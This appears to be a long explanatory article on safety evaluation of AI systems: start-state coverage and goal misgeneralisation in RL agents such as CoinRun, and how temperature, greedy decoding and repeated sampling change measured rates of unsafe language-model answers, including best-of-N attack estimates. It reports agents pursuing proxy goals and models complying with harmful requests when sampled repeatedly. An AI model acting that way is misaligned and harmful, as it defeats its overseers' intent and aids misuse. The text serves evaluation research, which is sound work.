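| 3 | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 15 | 3% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

If one of 30 possible starts is unsafe, 30 episodes with random starts will miss it about a third of the time, because some starts come up more than once and others not at all. Running each start once takes the same number of episodes and always finds it. Passing all 30 proves that there are no failures from those starts, but only if the game has no other randomness, such as sticky actions.

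### The coin that never moved

CoinRun shows that a test can vary almost everything and still miss a failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach that end reliably, and there were too many layouts for it to have relied on a memorised sequence of moves.

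The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

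Testing on more ordinary levels, however many, would not have revealed this. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that heads for the coin behaves the same as one that only moves right, so the tester has to move the coin to tell them apart.

The failure rate also needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple program that chose at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.5%, because many of the coins lay on its path. The agent's 59.1% therefore doesn't show that it was usually pursuing the coin.

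The 3.6-point gap is too large to be due to chance with so many levels. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The 41% figure is right for how often the agent misses coins in levels like these, but random positions hide most of the problem if the tester wants to know whether the agent pursues coins at all. A better test for that would place every coin off the route that a rightward-moving agent takes. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

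### How much variation is enough?

Early results suggested that a little variation in training would solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

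Later work is less encouraging. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games, each with a true goal and a substitute that an agent could learn instead. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner during training, so it can do well by just going to that corner. When training levels were chosen at random in the ordinary way, agents in two of the games kept following the wrong goal until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third game, 1% was enough.

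They also prove a result that explains why rare levels may not help. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent that follows the wrong goal can lose at most α from its average score, since it does as well as possible on all other levels. If training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible, the wrong goal can survive when α is at most ε.

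The same arithmetic applies to testing. If 1% of levels distinguish between the goals and the agent fails on all of them, its true failure rate on that mix of levels is 1%. A test of 100 levels drawn from the same mix has a 37% chance of including none of the levels where the agent fails. If the cheese moves around freely in actual use, the failure rate there will be far higher.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In the cheese game, these methods worked when only 1% of levels were separating levels. However, they depend on accurate estimates of the best possible result. In the most complex of the three games, one version did worse than ordinary random training because its estimates were biased.

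Moving objects around is also only one kind of variation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again on another object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

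Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second. An agent can therefore have a stable preference that a test never reveals because the relevant pair of objects never appears. Running the same pair in thousands of new mazes would measure one preference very precisely but would not measure the others.

It is hard to know in advance which features to vary. Shape tended to influence Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

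### When random starts overstate failures

Random starts can also produce failures that would be rare or impossible in use, for example when no agent could succeed from the chosen start. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by at most 8 metres per second each second needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a tester places it at a random distance of up to 100 metres from a wall that it can't steer around, even a perfect driver would crash from 25% of the starts.

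Some of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for testing are unwinnable in this way. Their generator puts a wall in each free square with 25% probability and does not check that the mouse can reach the cheese. Since nobody could expect a perfect score, they compare their results with those of agents trained entirely on such mazes. Langosco and colleagues avoided the problem by putting coins only in accessible places.

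In a maze, a tester can identify exactly which starts are unwinnable by using a standard algorithm to find the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese. If no path exists, no agent could succeed. Suppose an agent fails in 120 of 1,000 mazes, and 80 of those have no path. Its raw failure rate is 12%, but its failure rate in the 920 winnable mazes is 40/920, or 4.3%.

Most environments are too complicated for an exact answer, but the tester can still search for actions that avoid a violation. Giacobbe and colleagues built a shield that simulates possible sequences of actions a few steps ahead and steers the agent away from those that lead to a violation. With a five-step search, DQN and IQN satisfied all the shallow properties without any retraining, so the starts had not made their earlier violations of those properties unavoidable.

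The number of action sequences to search grows exponentially with the number of steps. Atari games allow up to 18 actions, so a five-step search can involve 1.9 million sequences. A search that short also can't settle cases where the mistake came much earlier. In Bowling, for example, the agent throws hundreds of frames before the ball misses every pin.

Another check is to have other agents or people try the same starts. If any succeeds, the start is winnable. In the CoinRun tests, Armstrong and colleagues also ran an agent trained with their proprietary method, and it collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. At least 12 or 13 points of the standard agent's 41% failure rate were therefore avoidable.

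A start that defeats every agent may still have a solution that none of them found. A tester who drops all such starts may discard the hardest winnable cases and so hide failures. Reporting these starts separately is safer.

The other cause of overstated failures is starting the agent in a state it would never reach by itself. This is especially likely with human starts, because people get into situations that a trained agent avoids. Suppose an agent would reach half of the starting states in its own play and fails from 1% of them, but would never reach the other half and fails from 20% of those. The test gives a failure rate of 10.5%, about ten times the rate for the states the agent would reach.

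To check for this, a tester can record the states the agent visits in ordinary runs and compare them with the starts in the test. Exact matches will be rare in a complex environment, so the tester has to compare a few relevant features, such as speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. A simpler option is to start test episodes from states in the agent's own runs.

A state that is missing from the records may still be reachable. If it doesn't appear in 3,000 runs, the agent could reach it in up to about one run in 1,000. If an agent fails as rarely as the humanoid, which fell about once in 110,000 random starts, 3,000 runs could easily miss the states that lead to a fall.

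People can also put an agent in a state it would not reach alone. A driver may hand over control of a car during a skid, or someone may set a robot down at the top of a staircase. If this happens in use, the test should include those starting states.

Even an unwinnable state can belong in the target rate if the agent's own actions lead to it. The car in the example might approach the wall too fast and be 15 metres away at 20 metres per second. If this happens once in 10,000 drives, the crashes add 0.01 percentage points to the car's risk per drive. A test that starts a quarter of its episodes in such states would add 25 points.

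## How does sampling temperature change the rate of unsafe answers?

Most of the randomness in a language model test comes from the random draw of each token, whereas for an agent it usually comes from the environment and the starting state. Temperature sets how random the token draw is. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, notes that safety benchmarks typically try each prompt once per configuration, often at temperature 0. Most chatbots run at higher temperatures, so a test at temperature 0 measures their risk per use only if temperature has little effect on the rate of unsafe answers.

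### How temperature changes the odds

At each step, a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit. At temperature T, the software draws token i with probability

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. For any other temperature, the formula is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0, where the formula would divide by zero, software uses greedy decoding instead.

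Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses a request or gives an unsafe answer. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, which are the unsafe probability divided by the safe one:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

A failure probability of 1% means odds of 1/99. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become (1/99)² = 1/9,801, or a probability of about 0.01%. The table follows this prompt and another with a failure probability of 60%:

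| Temperature | Rare failure | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 32 | 55% |
| 1 | 1% | 300 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 2,130 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 29,400 | 69% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | No number is enough | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes rare failures rarer and common failures more common. If a chatbot runs at temperature 1, a test at 0.5 misses almost all instances of the rare failure and overstates the rate of the common one. If the chatbot runs at 0.5, a test at 1 understates the rate of the common failure and overstates that of the rare one about 100-fold.

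### Why the average can stay still

These opposite effects can largely cancel in a test set. Take 100 prompts, of which 95 have a failure probability of 1% at temperature 1 and five have a failure probability of 60%. The last column gives the flip rate for five answers per prompt, which is the share of prompts that get both safe and unsafe answers:

| Temperature | Average failure rate | Flip rate |
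|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 9.2% |

The average rate of unsafe answers stays within two percentage points as temperature changes, and it is lowest near 0.7. Lowering the temperature from there makes the five bad prompts produce unsafe answers more often, and raising it makes the other 95 begin to produce them.

A greedy test of these prompts misses some of the risk, even though it gives a slightly higher failure rate than ordinary use at temperature 1. Only five prompts fail in the greedy test, but the other 95 account for about a quarter of the failures at temperature 1. A developer who fixed the five would see no failures in the greedy test and still have a failure rate of about 1% in use.

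### Real answers are many tokens long

Temperature acts on each token separately, so the odds formula doesn't apply to a whole answer. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model opens with "I" 40% of the time and then refuses, and opens with "Sure" or "Here" 30% of the time each and then gives an unsafe answer. Its failure rate is 60%, but greedy decoding always produces a refusal because "I" is the most probable opening. A model with many ways to refuse and one way to comply could always give an unsafe answer under greedy decoding, even if it usually refuses at temperature 1.

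Refusals may well be more uniform than unsafe answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful requests under greedy decoding began with the words "I'm sorry, but I". If a model's unsafe answers open in more varied ways, greedy decoding will produce refusals even on some prompts where the model usually complies when sampled.

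Temperature can also have a stronger effect on rare failures when responses are longer. Suppose a refusal is 50 tokens long and, at temperature 1, has a 0.1% chance of turning into compliance at each token. The total chance of failure is then 4.9%. At temperature 0.5, the chance per token falls to one in a million and the total to 0.005%. If the 4.9% chance of failure depended on a single token instead, the same change in temperature would reduce it only to 0.26%, which is about 50 times as high as for the 50-token refusal.

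Most software also has a top-p setting that removes unlikely tokens before sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If top-p is 0.9 and a refusal token has a probability of 99%, that token is the only one kept, so an unsafe alternative with a probability of 1% can't occur even at temperature 1. A tester can therefore hide rare failures while reporting a temperature that matches ordinary use.

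### What happens in real models

Larsen tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, taken from the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Top-p was off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance, and a prompt counted as a flip if its five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label:

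| Flip rate | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The flips at temperature 0 come from hardware and the judge, so the rise of 11.6 points reflects the effect of temperature better than the final 19.4% does. More than half of that rise occurred by temperature 0.3, which many people would consider close to greedy decoding.

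The flips at 0.3 probably come from prompts where the model is about as likely to refuse as to comply. By the odds formula, a 40% chance of failure at temperature 1 is still 21% at 0.3, but a 1% chance falls to about 1 in 4.5 million. A test at 0.3 can therefore detect inconsistent answers to borderline requests while missing nearly all of a model's rare failures.

Many of the borderline requests were about copyright. Larsen pooled Llama 3.1 8B's 20 answers to each prompt and called the prompt unstable if fewer than 16 had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A high flip rate doesn't by itself mean that a model's answers to the most dangerous requests are inconsistent.

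Flips became more common as temperature rose, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. The paper's label counts imply that compliance averaged about 6% over all four temperatures, and so about 7% over the other three. Larsen suggests that answers at temperature 1 may have been less coherent and so less helpful for harmful requests. But these models normally write well at that temperature, so this explanation would require a lot of incoherence, which Larsen did not measure separately. Some of the drop could instead come from prompts that the models usually comply with, since a higher temperature makes refusals more likely on those.

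A larger experiment also found that the average stayed fairly steady while individual answers varied. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and varied the precision at which each model's weights were stored. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 answers.

Higher temperatures sharply raised the flip rates of the more vulnerable models, even where the average rate of unsafe answers changed only modestly. The highest flip rate was 53.0%, at temperature 1, so this figure doesn't describe a typical model. It also isn't directly comparable with Larsen's 19.4%, because flip rates depend on the number of answers per prompt and the number of labels the judge can choose from.

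Lower precision usually made little difference to safety. Storing the weights in 4 bits left the rate of unsafe answers unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Low precision and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects, so a tester can study them separately without missing much.

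### Why the average can move in either direction

In Broadwater's experiments, the failure rate rose with temperature in one case and fell in another. In a preliminary study, Gemma 3N's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The main study used 90 new prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N were fairly stable, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

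At least three points of that five-point fall must have come from fewer incoherent answers, which Broadwater counts as failures, so the fall does not mean that GPT-OSS-20B became better at refusing. At temperature 0, 6.1% of the model's answers were incoherent, and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse clearly. Even if the harmful and unclear answers had disappeared completely, that would explain less than two points of the fall. Greedy decoding is known to produce repetitive text, which may be why incoherent answers were most common at temperature 0.

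Changing the prompts had a much larger effect than changing the temperature. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N's failure rate was 5.5% on the preliminary prompts and 19.5% on the main ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in the preliminary study added about two percentage points.

Most other tests treat incoherent answers as harmless, which can make a very high temperature look safe. Suppose the most probable next token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 unlikely tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the most probable token's probability falls to 50%, and at 2 it falls to 9%. Each unlikely token is still improbable, but the model becomes likely to pick one of them, and the answer soon turns into nonsense.

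The same set of answers can then support opposite conclusions. Say that a model gives 10 unsafe answers and 90 refusals at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it gives 8 unsafe answers, 32 refusals and 60 incoherent answers. Compared with the original 10%, the failure rate is:

- 8% if incoherent answers count as safe
- 20% if the tester leaves them out
- 68% if they count as failures

If the deployed system runs at temperature 2, the 8% figure correctly measures the risk of harmful advice. However, the share of coherent answers that were unsafe doubled, so the figure does not show that the model became more willing to refuse. Reporting incoherent answers separately avoids confusing them with refusals.

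Higher temperatures can also raise the rate of unsafe answers by weakening refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in models given extra training on new data. It reports higher average harmfulness at 0.7 for every Llama-based model, but no clear effect for the Mistral-based models. The averages cover five training runs with different seeds, so one unusual run is less likely to have caused the difference.

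Howard and colleagues ran seven models on 2,650 prompts, first with greedy decoding and then with ten seeds at each of three temperatures, the highest being 2. They used methods that remove unlikely tokens to help keep answers coherent at high temperatures. A majority vote of three judge models decided which answers were refusals, and incoherent answers did not count.

At temperature 2, the models still refused 91.9% of the time when given prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest refusal rate, 84.0%, on a set of jailbreak prompts, and Gemma-4-12B had the highest, 97.9%. With ten tries per prompt, the models gave at least one coherent answer other than a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model.

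These figures don't give the overall change in the failure rate, because Howard and colleagues began with prompts that were refused under greedy decoding, where raising the temperature could only reduce the number of refusals. A higher temperature may also have produced new refusals on prompts that got unsafe answers under greedy decoding, as the odds formula implies for common failures. In addition, about half of the 2,650 prompts were harmless requests. Models refuse some of these, and answering one at temperature 2 is an improvement.

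Howard and colleagues also tested prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the answers to these prompts were harmful. The larger danger for these models was therefore that they would stop refusing, although even a 1% failure probability matters when someone can ask many times. Attackers can also search for the most harmful setting, and earlier research found that varying the decoding settings could substantially raise the rate of harmful answers from models with safety training.

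### Is greedy decoding enough?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests should not rely on greedy decoding alone. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and greedy decoding produces only one of them. If that answer is safe, the test records no risk for the prompt, however likely an unsafe answer is when the model is sampled.

They also compare the greedy failure rate with the any-failure rate at 8:

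| Model | Greedy | Any of eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points |

Joshi and colleagues conclude from these figures that greedy tests miss more of the risk in more capable models. Such tests would miss 20% of the any-failure rate for Phi-2 but 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. However, the percentage-point gap between the any-failure rate and the greedy failure rate is almost the same for the last four models in the table. The missed share grows because greedy failures become rarer, not because the failures that greedy tests miss become more common.

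The numbers are weak evidence because, according to the table's caption, the pattern comes from "our simulations". The comparison also changes the temperature and the number of tries together. In the paper's graphs, many models have unsafe-answer rates near zero with one sampled answer, and the rates climb with more tries, which suggests that repetition causes most of the gap. This supports the claim that greedy tests understate the risk posed by someone who keeps asking. It doesn't show that they understate the risk per use, and they can also overstate that risk.

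Even without those simulations, the definition of greedy decoding implies that no number of greedy tests can measure the probability of an answer that greedy decoding never gives. Larsen's flip rates show that real models give different answers to many prompts when they sample.

The main argument for greedy decoding is repeatability. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is essential for some purposes, such as checking software for unintended changes or reconstructing a past incident. An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer needs to reproduce that answer. Greedy tests also take less compute, since one answer per prompt is usually enough. Broadwater uses temperature 0 for the main results partly to keep them comparable with existing benchmarks.

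Measuring a failure rate doesn't require getting the same answers each time. If a model has an average failure rate of 5% on 876 prompts, sampling one answer per prompt gives a measured rate with a standard deviation of at most 0.7 percentage points, so a second tester will see different failures but get a similar rate.

Greedy decoding can also be a poor way to detect changes in a model. In the one-token example, an update could raise a prompt's failure probability from 1% to 40% without changing the greedy answer, so a developer who relied on greedy tests would miss it. Another update could raise the probability from 49% to 51%, which would barely affect users, but the developer would reject it because the greedy failure rate would rise from 0% to 100%.

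Greedy decoding gives the right failure rate if the deployed system also uses it. If the deployed system samples, a greedy test is useful for reproducing known cases, but the tester needs sampled answers to estimate the risk to users.

### Which models let a tester set the temperature?

Providers no longer let users choose the temperature for some recent models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for using that Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud service, states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to models from many providers, a request with any other temperature or top-p returns an error. Evaluators therefore cannot test this model with greedy decoding through these services.

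With a fixed temperature, testers can't accidentally choose a setting that customers never use. But they also lose a way to make rare failures more common so they can study them, and they have to allow for sampling noise in every result. The remaining choice, the top-p setting, could also matter. Setting top-p to 0.99 instead of turning it off excludes an unsafe token with a probability of 0.5% if the more probable tokens already add up to 99%.

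Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, similarly doesn't let users change the temperature of its kimi-k2.6 model and fixes top-p at 0.95, according to its documentation. Its older models had default temperatures of 0, 0.6 or 1, depending on the series. If two testers ran different older models at their default temperatures, one could therefore have decoded greedily while the other sampled, and they could have mistaken the effect of temperature for a difference in safety.

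GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and top-p only with reasoning effort set to "none", according to an OpenAI rule quoted in a code contribution on GitHub. Reasoning is the text that a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Some earlier models were stricter. An error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, states that only the default temperature of 1 works.

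Under the GPT-5.4 rule, a tester who wants temperature 0 must also turn off reasoning. If customers use the model with reasoning on, the test differs from ordinary use in both temperature and reasoning, and either could change the failure rate. To separate the two effects, the tester can run the model without reasoning at temperatures 0 and 1, then compare the temperature 1 result with a run at the default temperature with reasoning on.

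Even that comparison isn't possible with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's migration guide for developers, the model determines when and how much it reasons, and a request to turn reasoning off returns an error. When it reasons, it may sample hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, so the example with a single choice between refusing and complying is an especially rough guide to such models.

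A service that ignores a temperature setting without returning an error can mislead testers more easily. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that requests to that model will succeed if they include a temperature, but the temperature will have no effect. A tester could run the model at "temperature 0" and "temperature 1", find the same failure rate and wrongly conclude that the model's safety does not depend on temperature.

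Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes a sample request to Gemini 3.5 Flash with a temperature of 0 and a seed of 5, but the sample doesn't prove that either setting changes the answers. Google Cloud has promised only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is reused, and doesn't guarantee identical output.

A tester can quickly check whether a temperature setting works by asking for something with many equally good answers, such as a random animal, 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at temperature 1. If the answers are equally varied at both temperatures, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

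Most of the experiments on temperature use open models, many of them small, partly because testers who run an open model on their own computers can choose any temperature, top-p and seed. GPT-4o, the only closed model in Broadwater's comparison, had a fairly stable failure rate between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, but a result from one older model is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

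## What changes when the same prompt is asked many times?

Sampled answers to the same prompt can differ, so a tester who collects several needs a rule for combining their labels, and three such rules are common.

The average rate is the share of all answers that are unsafe. The any-failure rate at k is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer among k. The majority label counts a prompt as unsafe only if more than half of its answers are unsafe. If a test has m prompts with failure probabilities p₁ to pₘ, and each try is independent, the expected values of the first two are:

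average rate = (p₁ + … + pₘ)/m

any-failure rate at k = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^k + … + (1 − pₘ)^k]/m

With many answers per prompt, the share of prompts with an unsafe majority label approaches the share whose failure probability is above 50%.

The average failure rate measures the risk per use, and the any-failure rate measures the risk when someone asks k times. The majority label gives the model's usual response to each prompt, so it may be a poor measure of either risk.

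### Two models that both average 1%

Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average rate of 1%. The table adds a third model, which fails 10% of the time on a tenth of the prompts:

| Model | Average rate | Any failure in 10 | Any failure in 100 | Unsafe majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 0% |
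| A tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average failure rate per try, the any-failure rate (the share of prompts that fail at least once) is highest when every prompt is equally risky, because repeated failures on the same prompt count only once. With k tries per prompt, it lies between the average rate and 1 − (1 − average rate)^k. For an average of 1% and 100 tries, the range is 1% to 63%.

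Whether the first or the last model is more dangerous depends on what an attacker wants. Someone who needs an unsafe answer to one particular prompt and tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it from the first model and a 1% chance from the last. Someone who would accept an unsafe answer to any of 100 prompts can try each of them once, with a 63% chance of success on the first model and certain success on the last if the 100 prompts include the one that always fails.

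Real failures are usually somewhere between these extremes. In Larsen's experiment, each model answered each request 20 times, and about 6% of the answers fully complied. If every model-request pair had been equally likely to produce full compliance, about 71% of pairs would have done so at least once. Only 454 of the 3,504 pairs (13%) did.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how far the any-failure rate can climb. They took 313 harmful requests from a test set called StrongREJECT, with no added text designed to get around a model's safety training. Five models gave one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1:

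| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with any harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of samples. But repetition clearly has an effect, because the share of requests with a harmful answer rose steadily for every model as the number of samples grew.

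The ranking of two models also reversed. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. This can happen when one model has a few fairly risky prompts and another has many slightly risky ones. For example, a model that fails 10% of the time on 5% of prompts will fail at least once on about 3.3% of all prompts after 10 tries each, and on 5% after 1,000. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time on half of all prompts, the share rises from 0.5% to 32%. A tester who compares models at one number of tries can therefore pick the less safe one for users who make many more.

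The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one answer judged harmful, not the share of answers that were harmful. If each of those requests had produced one harmful answer in 10,000, only 0.0074% of all answers would have been harmful. Some requests must have failed more often than that, but the any-failure rate doesn't measure how much more often. It also includes any false alarms from the judge, which accumulate with repeated attempts just as real failures do.

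The remaining 26% of requests are not known to be safe either. By the 3/n rule, a request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts could still have a failure probability of up to 0.03%. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 300 harmful answers.

The results are strong evidence that testers can learn little about these models' rare failures from a single greedy answer. They are weaker evidence about today's leading systems, because the five models are small and did no reasoning before answering, and each request was a single message rather than part of a conversation.

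### What agreement with the majority leaves out

Few testers can afford 10,000 answers per prompt, so it would be useful to know how many are enough. Larsen's advice is to use at least three, and ten or more for decisions about deployment. It rests on Llama 3.1 8B's answers at four temperatures with five seeds each. For each request, Larsen took the most common label among the 20 answers as the correct one, then checked how often a smaller random draw from the same answers gave that label. The other columns repeat the exercise at a single temperature, with the most common label among its five answers as the reference:

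| Answers per request | All temperatures | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

The figures of 100% carry no information, since in those cases the draw includes every answer that determined the reference label.

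Larsen concludes that a test with one answer per prompt misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts. "Misclassifies" is a fair description if the test is meant to find the model's usual response, but a tester who wants to measure failures may be looking for some of the answers that differ from it.

If a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time on every prompt, sampling one answer per prompt gives a measured failure rate of 10% on average, which is correct. But the majority label for every prompt is "safe", so under Larsen's method each unsafe answer would count as an error and agreement would be 90%. Taking the majority of three answers per prompt raises agreement to 97.2% but lowers the measured failure rate to 2.8%. With 20 answers, agreement is nearly perfect and the measured failure rate is close to zero.

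Asking the same prompt more times helps only if the tester pays attention to the less common answers. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer 10% of the time, three answers will all be safe 73% of the time, and 20 answers will all be safe 12% of the time. The tester needs 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The 98.7% agreement at temperature 0 is agreement with the most common label among five greedy answers. It shows only that repeated greedy decoding usually gets the same label, not that one greedy answer is enough to test a chatbot that samples.

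Among the 454 pairs in Larsen's data with at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number of tries before the first such answer was two, and 69% of the pairs were expected to produce one within five tries. These figures leave out most of the rare failures. A request that gets compliance once in 1,000 tries has only a 2% chance of getting it in 20 answers, so it would usually not be counted.

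The majority label does measure the target rate when the deployed system itself takes a vote, as Larsen recommends for high-stakes uses. If a system generates three answers and follows the majority on whether to refuse, a prompt that fails 10% of the time per answer will fail 2.8% of the time in use. The any-failure rate for three answers, 27%, would overstate the risk almost tenfold.

### Forecasting many attempts from a few

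A tester who already has at least k answers per prompt can estimate the any-failure rate at k without a forecast. If c of a prompt's n answers were unsafe, the estimate for that prompt is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no unsafe ones. With two unsafe answers out of 20, the estimate for five tries is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%. Putting the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 41.0%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

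The shortcut does much worse when k is larger than the number of answers. A prompt with a failure probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 tries. The shortcut would then give a failure probability of zero for any number of tries, although the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries is 99%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER to deal with this. It estimates how failure probabilities are spread across the whole set of prompts, instead of estimating each one separately:

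1. The tester makes n attempts on each prompt and counts the failures.
2. A computer fits a Beta distribution to the counts. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The fit allows for chance, so a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts can still have a small failure probability.
3. The fitted curve gives a forecast for a larger number of attempts, N.

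Under a Beta distribution, the share of prompts that have not yet failed shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The version of SABER that worked best starts from the share observed at n attempts:

share with no failure at N ≈ share with no failure at n × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 40% of prompts have not failed after 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by (1/10)^0.3, or about 0.5. The forecast is that 20% will still not have failed, so the any-failure rate will be 80%. A smaller α means that more prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, so the rate climbs more slowly. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and links a small α to a rapid rise, which contradicts its own formula.)

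Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the any-failure rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the forecasts with the measured rates. Across the 12 combinations, SABER's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In one case, the measured rate was 75.2%, SABER's forecast was 74.3% and the shortcut's was 63.4%.

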